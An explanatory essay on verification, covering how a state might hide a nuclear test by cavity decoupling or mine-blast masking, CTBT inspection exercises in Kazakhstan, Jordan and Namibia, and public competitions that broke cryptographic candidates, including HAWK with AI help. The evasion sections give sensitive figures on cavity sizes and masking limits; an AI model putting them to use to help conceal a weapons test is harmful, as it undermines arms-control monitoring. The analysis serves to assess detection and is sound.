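Sources disagree about whether the Azgir test stayed hidden. The National Research Council reports that many stations in Europe and Asia recorded it, as did stations as far away as Canada, and that news reports at the time said it was promptly identified as a decoupled test. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) states that decoupling concealed it from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. The council's account is more convincing because it gives a magnitude and cites measurements at distances of up to 2,760 kilometers.

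Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. For a fully decoupled 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated decoupling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 cycles per second. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so this helps monitors mainly when they have stations within about 1,600 kilometers. Recordings made 27 kilometers from the Mississippi tests suggest that the type of wave also matters. At 25 cycles per second, *Experimental spectral analysis of SALMON/STERLING decoupling* found that Salmon's compressional waves were 17 times as strong as Sterling's, while its surface waves were about 100 times as strong.

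### A five-kiloton test near magnitude 3

Suppose a state wants to hide a 5-kiloton test. By the Kazakhstan formula, a tamped explosion would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(5), or about 5.0. A decoupling factor of 70 would lower that by log₁₀(70), or 1.85, to about 3.1.

In 2007, the primary IMS network had a 10% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.0 event in Asia, Europe and North Africa, and a 90% chance at magnitude 3.4. If the chance rises between those points along a normal curve, the network would detect the hidden test about one time in four. But for small explosions the National Research Council uses a steeper formula, in which magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield. That formula puts the same test at magnitude 3.3 and the chance of detection at about three in four, so an evader who relied on the wrong formula could badly misjudge the risk.

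The council estimates that hiding a 5-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 73 meters across, some 900 meters down in salt. Its volume would be about 200,000 cubic meters, or 80 Olympic swimming pools. Even this may be too small. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that the Azgir cavity, which was almost the same size, could fully decouple only about 3 kilotons. The council's own figure for a 1-kiloton explosion, a diameter of 50 meters, scales up to 85 meters for 5 kilotons.

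The cheapest way to make such a cavity is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven volumes of fresh water for each volume of salt removed. For 200,000 cubic meters, the state would have to find 1.4 million cubic meters of water and dispose of the brine without attracting attention. It would then have to empty the cavity, because brine transmits the blast's energy efficiently to the surrounding salt, but an empty cavity may collapse. Nobody is known to have tested a nuclear device in a cavity made this way. The state could instead reuse a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion, but monitors know where all the suitable ones are.

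Hard rock is more common than thick salt, but it is harder to excavate and has cracks that can let radioactive gas escape. No country is known to have tried a decoupled nuclear test in hard rock.

### Hiding behind a mine blast

In a second method, monitors record the explosion but mistake it for routine mining. The evader fires the device at a working mine at nearly the same moment as a large quarry blast. The mine gives the evader an excuse to dig, and monitors are used to seeing signals from it. Large blasts are common, and American mines set off about 30 a day that each use more than 50 tons of explosive. Some use more than 10 kilotons.

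Mines usually divide their explosive into small charges, typically of less than 100 kilograms, and fire them in sequence, which breaks the rock more effectively and causes less vibration. The largest sequences last tens of seconds. They produce a long, weak seismic signal, while a nuclear device produces a sharp one because it releases its energy almost instantly. In 1998 Khalturin and colleagues surveyed blasting in the former Soviet Union and found that it usually produced waves 30 to 100 times weaker than a single explosion of the same total size. At a few sites the waves were only about three times weaker, so a blast there would provide better cover for a nuclear test.

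In 1993 Smith tested masking by studying records of real mine blasts together with records of single explosions. Several features revealed a single shot inside a delayed blast. Smith concluded that the hidden shot could be no more than 10% of the total explosive.

The National Research Council applied this rule to the IMS catalog for 2007 and 2008. It found six regions that regularly produced events above magnitude 3.5 and identified them as mining regions because the events all occurred in daylight. The largest events were close to magnitude 4. A blast of magnitude 3.9 corresponds to a single tamped explosion of roughly 200 to 600 tons, and 10% of that is 20 to 60 tons. Elsewhere the council gives a limit of "a few hundred tons". It may have reached the higher figure by taking 10% of the explosive in the largest blasts, as Smith stated the rule, instead of 10% of the equivalent single explosion.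 Under either limit, masking alone would not hide a one-kiloton test.

A mine could also conceal the digging of a decoupling cavity, but the evader would then face the difficulties of both methods. The biggest mine blasts take place at the surface, while a nuclear device has to be deep enough to contain its radioactive gases. Monitors can check whether a seismic signal came with the low-frequency sound in the air that a surface blast produces and a deep explosion does not. If the mine blasts frequently, they can also compare a suspicious signal with many earlier ones from the same mine.

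The National Academy of Sciences noted that a state might claim a suspicious signal came from one large chemical charge. Even with better seismology, other countries would struggle to check this claim, because the treaty makes reports of such explosions voluntary, and they might not win support for an on-site inspection.

The council dismissed other schemes. An evader who waited to test during a large earthquake might wait for years, and modern stations can separate the explosion's signal from the earthquake's. Current instruments would also distinguish a real earthquake from several explosions timed to imitate one. Small American tests that used carbon to absorb the explosion's energy did not succeed.

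### What an evader must get right at once

Both Academies reports list questions that a state planning a decoupled test would have to answer. The 2002 report has ten, and the 2012 report expands them. Together they require the state to:

- find suitable rock in a remote area that it controls;
- build a cavity of the right size, shape and depth, and dispose of the rock or brine in secret;
- prevent the cavity from collapsing before or during the test;
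- predict the decoupling factor from very few earlier experiments;
- make sure that the yield is not higher than planned;
- contain the radioactive gases;
- keep the signal below the thresholds of the IMS, foreign intelligence services and stations built to study earthquakes;
- keep everyone involved quiet;
- repeat all this as often as the weapon requires.

In 2002, judging by seismic detection alone, the largest test a state could hide appeared to be about 7 kilotons, which is the detection threshold of 100 tons multiplied by a decoupling factor of 70. The National Academy of Sciences called this figure "not plausible" because of the other obstacles to hiding a test, and concluded that a state could not reliably hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons. It also rejected claims that decoupling could hide 20 or even 50 kilotons. Even with their signals reduced by a factor of 70, those explosions would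 look like tests of about 290 and 710 tons, well above the threshold.

The 2012 report looked at the odds from the evader's side. Monitors usually quote the yield they would detect 90% of the time, but a cautious evader would want that chance to be no more than 10%, which means reducing the yield by a further factor of about three. The National Research Council calculated these limits from the networks of 2010:

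| Stations and chance of detection | Magnitude | Tamped | Decoupled in salt | Decoupled in hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within about 1,600 km, 10% | 2.2 | 6 tons | 400 tons | 100–200 tons |
| Within about 1,600 km, 90% | 2.8 | 20 tons | 1,600 tons | 400–900 tons |
| More distant, 10% | 3.0 | 40 tons | 2,500 tons | 700–1,400 tons |
| More distant, 90% | 3.4 | 90 tons | 6,200 tons | 1,700–3,600 tons |

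The figures for distant stations apply to Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America. The salt column assumes a factor of 70, which nobody has achieved above a kiloton, so the council warned against treating the table as a practical limit. It concluded that an evader in these regions would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10%. It considered evasion credible only below a few kilotons worldwide, and only up to a few hundred tons at well-monitored places.

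### The case for a more capable evader

Skeptics doubt that the obstacles would stop a determined state. In the Sandia report *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, Garbin treats decoupling as proven and the cost of mining a large cavity as the only real problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, opponents of the treaty see many opportunities for evasion and fear that secret tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

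They can also argue that an evader needs only one success. The National Research Council partly agrees, since a single test could confirm a repair to an existing warhead or show a new nuclear state that its first design works. But it replies that developing weapons has usually taken several tests, and the risk of discovery accumulates. A state with a 90% chance of hiding each test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three. Even so, a state might accept a 27% risk of discovery in return for a new warhead.

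The chance of overcoming all these obstacles also depends on how competent the evader is. A state with a 90% chance of overcoming each of ten independent obstacles would overcome all ten only 35% of the time, while a state with a 99% chance for each would succeed 90% of the time. The National Academy of Sciences thought that only states with extensive nuclear experience and suitable geology could hope to succeed. But those include the states whose tests would worry other governments most, and the 2012 report names Russia and China as the most capable.

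For years, Western seismologists overlooked 26 explosions at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, most of them below a kiloton. Nearby stations in Central Asia had recorded them, but those records became available only after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine. According to the National Research Council, a seismic array in Norway detected it. However, the analysis the council cites dates from 1993, a year after *The New York Times* reported the explosion, so the recording does not show that anyone recognized it as nuclear at the time.

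The Academies have good reason to rule out hidden tests of 10 kilotons or more, because the seismic signal alone would probably reveal them. Their lower limits rest partly on judgment. No red team is known to have tried building a large cavity in secret to see whether intelligence services would notice, so nobody has tested whether the non-seismic obstacles reduce the limit from 7 kilotons to 1 or 2.

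The council considers tests with a yield below about a ton essentially impossible to detect from a distance, but it could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from them.

### An alleged test and a new experiment

In February 2026, American officials accused China of using decoupling to hide a test at its Lop Nor site on June 22, 2020. According to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometers away. He saw very little possibility that it was anything other than a single explosion. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded".

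The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the IMS, reported that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the system can detect events consistent with nuclear tests of 500 metric tons or more. These two were far smaller, and the data were not enough to establish their cause. His threshold is more cautious than the Academies' estimates, perhaps because recording a signal is easier than showing what caused it. Seismologists needed several months to identify an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Russia's Arctic test site on December 31, 1992, as a small earthquake.

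Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons if the explosion was tamped in hard rock. Lop Nor has no thick salt, so the council's decoupling factors for hard rock, 20 to 40, would raise this to between 400 and 800 tons. The calculation shows only that a decoupled test of that size could have produced the signal. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* searched that day's recordings for waveforms resembling those of known events. It found small events that the official bulletin had missed, in places with more natural or industrial activity. It also estimates that a cavity about 20 meters in radius could hide a one-kiloton explosion from seismometers, but that material seeping through cracks would probably reveal the test.

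On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. The National Research Council had recommended new work on decoupling in 2012 because nearly all the data were decades old.

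However, a chemical explosion may be a poor guide to a nuclear one. In the simulations in *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, a cavity reduced the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion by a factor of about 50, but those from a chemical explosion by a factor of only about 12. If the same holds in a tunnel, a nuclear test there would be harder to detect than the chemical experiment suggests.

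## Test-ban inspection exercises with a role-played inspected state

The signals from Lop Nor in June 2020 were too weak to show what had caused them, and nobody could send inspectors to look. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections, but no state can request one until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) reports that eight of them had not ratified it by early 2015. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

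Exercises are therefore the only evidence of how a complete inspection would work. The CTBTO held large ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and started a third in Namibia in October 2026. The role-played hosts in Kazakhstan and Jordan had something to hide, unlike those in the British and Norwegian exercises, but scenario writers had decided in advance what it was and what traces it would leave.

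### How an inspection would work

Any member state could request an inspection, using IMS data, its own evidence or both. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favor. The inspectors would have to reach the country within six days and start work within 72 hours of arriving. Up to 40 of them could search up to 1,000 square kilometers.

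The deadlines are short because the evidence fades. The cavity left by an underground explosion begins to collapse, which causes small aftershocks that soon die away. Radioactive gases that seep to the surface also decay, with half-lives of 5.24 days for xenon-133 and 35 days for argon-37.

The treaty lists 17 techniques, and inspectors would start with the less intrusive ones. They would fly over the area, look for new roads or disturbed ground, set up seismometers and measure radiation. Within 25 days they would report to the Executive Council, which could end the inspection. Otherwise the inspectors could go on to methods such as ground-penetrating radar, magnetic mapping and drilling. An inspection could last 60 days and be extended by another 70.

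The host could protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing under managed access rules, which allow it to put an area of up to four square kilometers off limits. The inspectors would only report facts, and member states would decide whether the host had broken the treaty.

### Kazakhstan and Jordan

Both exercises used the maximum search area but far less than the maximum time. The figures below come from Mackby, who observed the Jordan exercise, and from the Arms Control Association's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*.

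| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Host and accuser | Arcania and Fiducia | Maridia and Alluvia |
| Participants | About 200, including observers | About 200 |
| Inspectors | 40 | 40 |
| Equipment | 50 tons | 150 tons |
| Techniques used | 10 | 15 |
| Length of inspection | 23 days | 30 days |
| Cost | About $7 million, plus donated equipment | About $20 million, including donations in kind |
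| What had happened in the script | An earthquake during preparations for a nuclear test | An underground nuclear explosion |

Besides the inspectors and the hosts, each exercise had controllers, who ran the script, and evaluators, who watched both sides.

The Kazakhstan exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site. In the script, the IMS recorded a magnitude 4.05 event there, and Arcania, the inspected state, said it was an earthquake. Its neighbor Fiducia was not convinced and reported increased military activity near the site and traces of radioactive caesium (Rebecca Johnson, *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, 2008).

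The scenario writers had planted about a dozen suspicious features, including trucks at an idle construction site, a patch of scraped ground, a new concrete platform over a borehole, and an isolated orange trailer and tent. The inspectors found most of them but could not tell whether they formed a pattern. According to the CTBTO, the exercise ended without evidence of a nuclear explosion. This was correct, because Arcania, the inspected state, had only been preparing a test when the earthquake struck. The tent covered the borehole, and the trailer was for the instruments.

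Wang Jun, who led the inspectors, called the scenario "very dubious". The treaty does not ban preparations for a test, and the organizers had told his team to look for signs of an explosion. John Walker, the British expert who led the Arcanian side, replied that there might well be nothing to find in a real inspection and that red herrings were legitimate. Walker has the better argument, since exercises in which the host is always guilty cannot test whether inspectors would accuse an innocent one.

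In Kazakhstan, the inspectors' seismometers detected and located a few small explosions, equivalent to kilograms of dynamite, that local people apparently set off at the edge of the search area. This was the most convincing result there because the explosions were not in the script, so nobody could have made them easy to find.

The evidence on radioactivity was weaker. The inspectors' surveys matched background measurements from just before the exercise, but the Kazakh authorities restricted soil sampling and did not allow anyone to analyze the air samples, so the controllers had to invent the results. Wang nevertheless said that if the relevant radioactive materials had been present, "we would have found them", a claim that an exercise with invented laboratory results cannot support.

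In Jordan, the organizers simulated the physical evidence more fully. The scenario writers came from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, and some had worked on nuclear testing for years. They considered 150 possible locations, set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals, and had radioactive gases added to some of the inspectors' samples before analysis.

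The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest and within ten days were concentrating on two. One had a locked door in a hillside that might have led to a tunnel. The other was an old quarry with fractured buildings, freshly plowed ground and a pipe with wires coming out of it. Gas from the soil at the quarry contained xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37, which one expert described to Mackby as potentially strong evidence of a nuclear explosion. Maridia blamed an earthquake and a medical isotope plant. The argon might have come from the quarry's limestone, but the xenon was much harder to explain.

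Experts who watched the search told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious signs and that the team had taken too few samples. The team was also slow to find radioactive iodine at the quarry. Several instruments failed, and rodents gnawed through cables almost every day.

Adding gas to the samples tested whether the inspectors would sample the right place and recognize what they found, but not whether enough gas would have reached the surface. Mackby notes that a fully contained explosion might release no gas, although this would be unusual. As with the fakes in Field Test 34, the inspectors' success depended partly on how difficult the organizers had made the task.

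### The host's instructions

According to Johnson, the organizers expected the Arcanians to "thwart and delay" the inspectors whether or not Arcania had tested a weapon, because it had other secrets to protect. Arcania refused to admit Fiducia's observer. It argued that the treaty required only one overflight, declared a no-fly zone, and closed other areas because of unexploded ammunition or old contamination. Its equipment specialist found broken seals on the inspectors' containers and insisted on checking the contents.

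After several rounds of negotiation, Arcania allowed flights over the no-fly zone to measure gamma radiation, but without cameras or binoculars. At one point there was talk of putting blinds on the helicopter's windows, as Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania*.

The worst dispute came halfway through. Arcania opened an area it had kept closed from the start, but declared a two-by-two-kilometer restricted site inside it and limited the inspectors' movements outside that site. Wang accepted the restricted site but argued that the treaty did not permit the extra limits. Walker told him to "take it or leave it", and Wang announced that his team would pack up the next day. They settled on another gamma-ray flight over the site.

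Near the end, Walker let Wang visit the site but kept him away from the trailer. When Wang asked for a soil sample, Walker collected it himself and handed it over. A cheating host could have chosen clean soil, so the sample was weak evidence.

Maridia also tried to delay the inspectors. When they wanted to bring in large machines to sample gas below the surface, its senior representative said that permission usually took three weeks, though the actual delay was a few days. In three weeks, about 94% of any xenon-133 would have decayed, so a host could eliminate much of the best evidence by delaying permission.

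Maridia's role was closer to a hostile negotiator's than a red team's, because it could obstruct the inspectors but had little freedom to devise its own ways of cheating. Mackby reports that only the control team knew the scenario in advance, so the people playing Maridia presumably had not chosen the test site or decided how to disguise it. Controllers also accompanied the teams to keep them within the scenario. Maridia's team had only about 25 people, many doing several jobs, while a real government could assign far more.

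### What a scripted exercise can test

Like the cooperative dismantlement exercises, scripted ones are good at exposing practical problems. In Kazakhstan, bad weather delayed the overflights for days, and impurities in the local diesel fuel repeatedly stopped the modern generators. Inspectors lost time because the search area had almost no roads.

The exercises also show where the rules are unclear. The teams in Kazakhstan worked from a 174-page test manual and disagreed about whether the host could comment on the inspectors' progress report before it went to Vienna. They also did not know how to handle information that inspectors had no right to collect but picked up by accident. A host could use either issue to delay or end a real inspection.

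A strong argument for using a script is that evaluators can then judge the search against a known answer. Forty inspectors sent to an empty desert would probably find nothing, and the organizers would learn little about whether they had searched well.

But the exercise scenario had to be solvable. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos, who led the group that created the event in Jordan, told Mackby that the exercise had to be "temporally logical to narrow the search area". A competent evader would try to remove the clues that allowed this, or plant others that led to the wrong place. The scenario writers could include tricks they knew about, and their experience of nuclear testing helped, but not methods that hadn't occurred to them.

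Both scripts also began with an event of about magnitude 4, which the IMS would be very unlikely to miss. A test muffled in a cavity might produce a much weaker signal, and other states might never notice it or request an inspection. The exercises therefore tested what happens after an evader fails to hide the seismic signal.

Two exercises are also too few to estimate how often inspectors would be right. The inspectors found no explosion in Kazakhstan, where the script had none, and found good evidence of one in Jordan, where it did. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have given both correct answers one time in four. Even Field Test 34, with far more judgments, left wide uncertainty. An exercise costs up to $20 million, so the CTBTO cannot repeat the whole inspection dozens of times, but it could repeat parts of it cheaply, for instance by giving different teams the same survey data to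 analyze.

A more demanding exercise would let the host's team plan its own concealment months ahead, without telling the scenario writers what it planned. The controllers would need to know enough to keep people safe and to establish afterwards what had happened. But the CTBTO, like the British and Norwegian organizers, has an interest in a good outcome, since one purpose of the 2008 exercise was to signal that years of preparation had succeeded.

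The evaluators have made fairly modest claims. Walker, who had played the Arcanian official in 2008, headed the evaluation team in 2014. In the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, he gave a preliminary verdict that the exercise had succeeded "on its own terms" and had improved on 2008. Those terms did not include catching a host that was free to devise its own deception. According to the *REPORT OF ON-SITE INSPECTION WORKSHOP-16*, reviews of the 2008 exercise had identified many parts of the inspection system that still needed development.

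Some participants found the Jordan scenario more plausible than the Kazakhstan one, but a 2025 conference abstract on *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* calls some artificiality "inevitable", partly because organizers have plenty of time to choose the location. A more basic limit is that organizers cannot set off a nuclear explosion, or as Malcolm Coxhead, who took part in 2008 and led the drafting of the inspection manual, put it, "we can't let one off for real". Full evaluation reports on the two exercises are hard to find, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how many planted clues the inspectors missed.

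### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The CTBTO planned to hold the third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*). In January of that year, the Sri Lankan government was still preparing for it and expected more than 10 million euros in revenue (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Defence, *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise*, 2025). The exercise did not take place, and in November 2025 the CTBTO (2025) announced that Namibia would host the third exercise in 2026. A public explanation for the change is hard to find.

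The Namibian exercise began on October 10, 2026. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that the organizers shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to the coastal Erongo Region, and that the participants include external evaluators and stand-in inspectors nominated by governments. Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) reports that inspectors are searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites.

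The design resembles that of the earlier exercises. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described it in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview by Chernenko for the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. International experts wrote the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground. Some participants play the inspected state, and others the states that asked for the inspection. Floyd called the result very realistic but said the site contains no nuclear material, so the controllers presumably must simulate at least some of the radioactive evidence.

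Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) claims that the exercise "will prove whether that capability can deliver when it is needed". That is too much to expect from one scripted search. The exercise was still under way in early November and due to end on the 20th, so it had not yet been evaluated. The evaluators could make the result more informative by publishing how many planted sites the inspectors found and how many innocent sites they treated as suspicious.

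## Public competitions to break cryptographic standards

Organizers can run only a few full inspection exercises, but anyone with a computer can copy a cryptographic design for free and attack it for years. Verification systems rely on such designs. For example, a host country that can forge a sensor's digital signature can send the inspector false readings without touching the sensor. Since 1997 NIST, the US standards institute, has chosen several major cryptographic standards by publishing the candidates and inviting everyone to try to break them.

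Designers publish because few people can test a secret design, and because a design is hard to keep secret once an adversary has the equipment. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. But even when a design is public, nobody can observe that it is secure, a difficulty Herley described. Every practical public-key system depends on an unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, and the main evidence for that assumption is years of failed attacks.

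### How a competition works

NIST publishes a call that sets out what a design must do and how strong it must be. Teams submit a specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks. Cryptographers then publish their attacks in papers or on NIST's mailing list. After a year or more, NIST drops some candidates, explains why in a report and starts another round. Along the way, teams may withdraw their designs or repair them, often by enlarging the keys. In a December post to the mailing list, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked on NIST's behalf for more attempts to break the current candidates. Liu noted that attacks had helped decide which designs became standards and correct mistakes in them.

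| Competition | Complete submissions | Late survivors | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (encryption), 1997–2000 | 15 | 5 | Rijndael |
| SHA-3 (hashing), 2007–2012 | 51 | 5 | Keccak |
| Post-quantum, 2016–2025 | 69 | 15 | Kyber, Dilithium, Falcon, SPHINCS+, HQC |
| Additional signatures, from 2022 | 40 | 9, now 8 | None yet |

The AES and SHA-3 competitions went smoothly. Attackers broke several weak entries early. They broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's cipher, at the same 1998 conference where its designers presented it. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full version of any of the ten finalists. Designs of this kind repeat a simple scrambling step many times, so designers can add repetitions as a safety margin.

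The post-quantum competition was riskier. A large quantum computer could break the public-key systems that protect most internet traffic, so in 2016 NIST asked for replacement digital signatures and ways for two computers to agree on a secret key. These designs need a mathematical structure that only the key's owner can exploit. If an attacker learns to exploit it too, extra repetitions will not help.

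### Rainbow and the cost of a second layer

Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005 whose public key is a list of quadratic equations in many variables. A signature is a solution that fits the message. Such equations are very hard to solve in general, but the key's owner knows a hidden change of variables that separates the variables into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar". Once the owner picks random values for the vinegar variables, the equations for the oil variables become linear and easy to solve. Rainbow uses this method in two layers, which makes its keys and signatures smaller than those of an older scheme, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), which uses it once.

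Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, showed that Rainbow's layers help an attacker much more than its designers had assumed. The layers leave a pattern in the public equations, which an attacker can use to set up a much smaller system. Solving that system reveals part of the secret key, and the rest is then fairly easy to recover. The attack took an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop to recover a key at the lowest security level in Rainbow's second-round submission. By then Rainbow had become one of three finalists for signatures.

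The attack showed that Rainbow's quadratic equations were easier to solve than its designers thought, not that quadratic equations are easy to solve in general. It did not break UOV, which is still a candidate in NIST's current signature competition, along with three related schemes.

Cryptographers actively attacked Rainbow for only part of the roughly 17 years before it fell. According to Beullens, the analysis seemed to have settled after 2008 and revived only because Rainbow entered the NIST competition. The quiet years mostly reflected a lack of interest, though they had looked like evidence of strength. Warnings came fairly quickly once the analysis resumed. A faster version of a known attack appeared during the second round, and by December 2020 Beullens had claimed that Rainbow's parameters no longer met NIST's requirements, as Cryptography FM's *Breaking the Rainbow Post-Quantum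 Cryptography Candidate!* (2020) discussed.

### SIKE and the extra points

SIKE, a method for two parties to agree on a key, was broken five months after Rainbow. It is built on SIDH, a 2011 protocol that uses elliptic curves and "isogenies", which are structure-preserving maps from one curve to another. Each party starts from the same public curve, applies a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it reaches. An attacker who could work out the isogeny from the two curves would have the secret.

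That problem appeared extremely hard. When Castryck and Decru (2022) began the work reported in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, the best known general attack took about p^(1/4) steps, where p is a prime that sets the size of the system. In SIKEp434, the version with the lowest security level, p has 434 binary digits, so the attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

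But SIKE also requires each party to publish where its secret isogeny sends certain points, because the other party needs this information to complete the calculation. Castryck and Decru showed that an attacker can recover the whole secret from these extra points, which the designers had assumed revealed nothing useful. The attacker guesses a small piece of the isogeny and uses the points to glue two curves into a surface. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that the surface will split into two curves again if the guess is right, and almost certainly will not if it is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm the secret piece by piece instead of having to guess it all at once.

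Onuki (2022), in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, explains that the attack solved the isogeny problem with the extra points but not the plain isogeny problem. Onuki reports that, on a single processor core, the attack took 62 minutes to break SIKEp434 and 20 hours and 37 minutes to break SIKEp751, the strongest version. The final version of the attack paper reduced the SIKEp434 time to about ten minutes.

On July 5, 2022, NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round, 25 days before the attack appeared. Anyone with the right software could check the result, and by August 8 Pope had published a separate implementation in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* (2022).

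Two earlier attacks, listed in 2023 slides by Castryck and Decru, had given some warning. One targeted versions with unbalanced parameters, and the other targeted users who kept the same key. Both exploited the extra points, but neither worked against SIKE as submitted. The successful attack used a theorem that came from research on surfaces and had been in print for 25 years. Apparently nobody who knew the theorem well had examined SIKE closely.

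Cash prizes had not exposed the flaw. In 2021 Microsoft offered $5,000 and $50,000 for breaking two scaled-down versions of SIKE. By the p^(1/4) rule, the smaller would take about 2⁴⁵ steps and the larger about 2⁵⁴. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the smaller one that year with an optimized form of the known attack, using up to ten years of processor-core time on a computing cluster in Luxembourg. Their result seemed to confirm the designers' estimates. Then Castryck and Decru's program solved the two challenges in about 4 and 6 minutes, according to the abstract posted to NIST's mailing list by Doge Protocol (2022) in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. The prizes had tested how much computation the known attack needed. They provided little evidence about whether a better attack existed, because scaling a system down makes the known attack feasible without making a new idea any easier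 to find.

### A false alarm about lattices

Kyber, Dilithium and Falcon all rely on the difficulty of finding the shortest distance between points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper describing a quantum attack on that problem (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024). If the attack had been correct, it would have undermined confidence in most of NIST's forthcoming standards.

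Specialists in lattices and quantum computing checked the proof for over a week, partly on the chat service Discord, until they found a mistake, according to the security firm AQtive Guard. Chen acknowledged that he could not fix it. On July 31, 2026, Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, circulated a draft that, if correct, would have threatened the same standards. According to Keyfactor, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks later that his argument could not lead to an efficient attack. Simon later revised the draft, but their proof still holds.

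Both corrections were quick because a single faulty step invalidates a proof. Even so, users did not know for a week or more whether their future standards were sound. A state looking for an excuse to reject another's signed monitoring data could have used that uncertainty.

### The additional signatures and attacks found with AI

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM (based on Kyber), ML-DSA (based on Dilithium), and SLH-DSA (based on SPHINCS+). A fourth, based on Falcon, was still a draft in August 2026, according to Encryption Consulting (2026). After publishing the first three, NIST also chose HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup to ML-KEM.

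In 2022 NIST also called for more signature schemes, preferably ones that do not use structured lattices. It received 50 submissions, accepted 40 and kept 14 for the second round (NIST, 2025). On May 14, 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) named the nine schemes that remained. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) gave the third round's expected length as about two years, and the round lost its first candidate within eleven weeks.

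That candidate was HAWK, the only one of the nine based on lattices. To break it, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that finding a certain kind of symmetry would reduce the problem to a lattice of roughly half the dimension. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices. HAWK had already been through two rounds of expert review over two years.

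The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant for attackers to practice on, from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. For HAWK-512, which was meant for real use, the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still infeasible. HAWK's team confirmed the attack and withdrew the design on July 29, the day after Anthropic published, because doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK uncompetitive. Anthropic sells the model, so its account of how little help the model had deserves some caution. The attack's validity does not depend on that account, because the code runs and HAWK's designers accepted the result. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) adds that a separate team had attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route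 with another model, GPT-5.6.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found the attack significant because it combined existing methods that nobody had connected, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*. An earlier attack broke SIKE in much the same way. Language models may be well suited to this kind of search because, as *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) points out, they have been trained on almost all the published literature.

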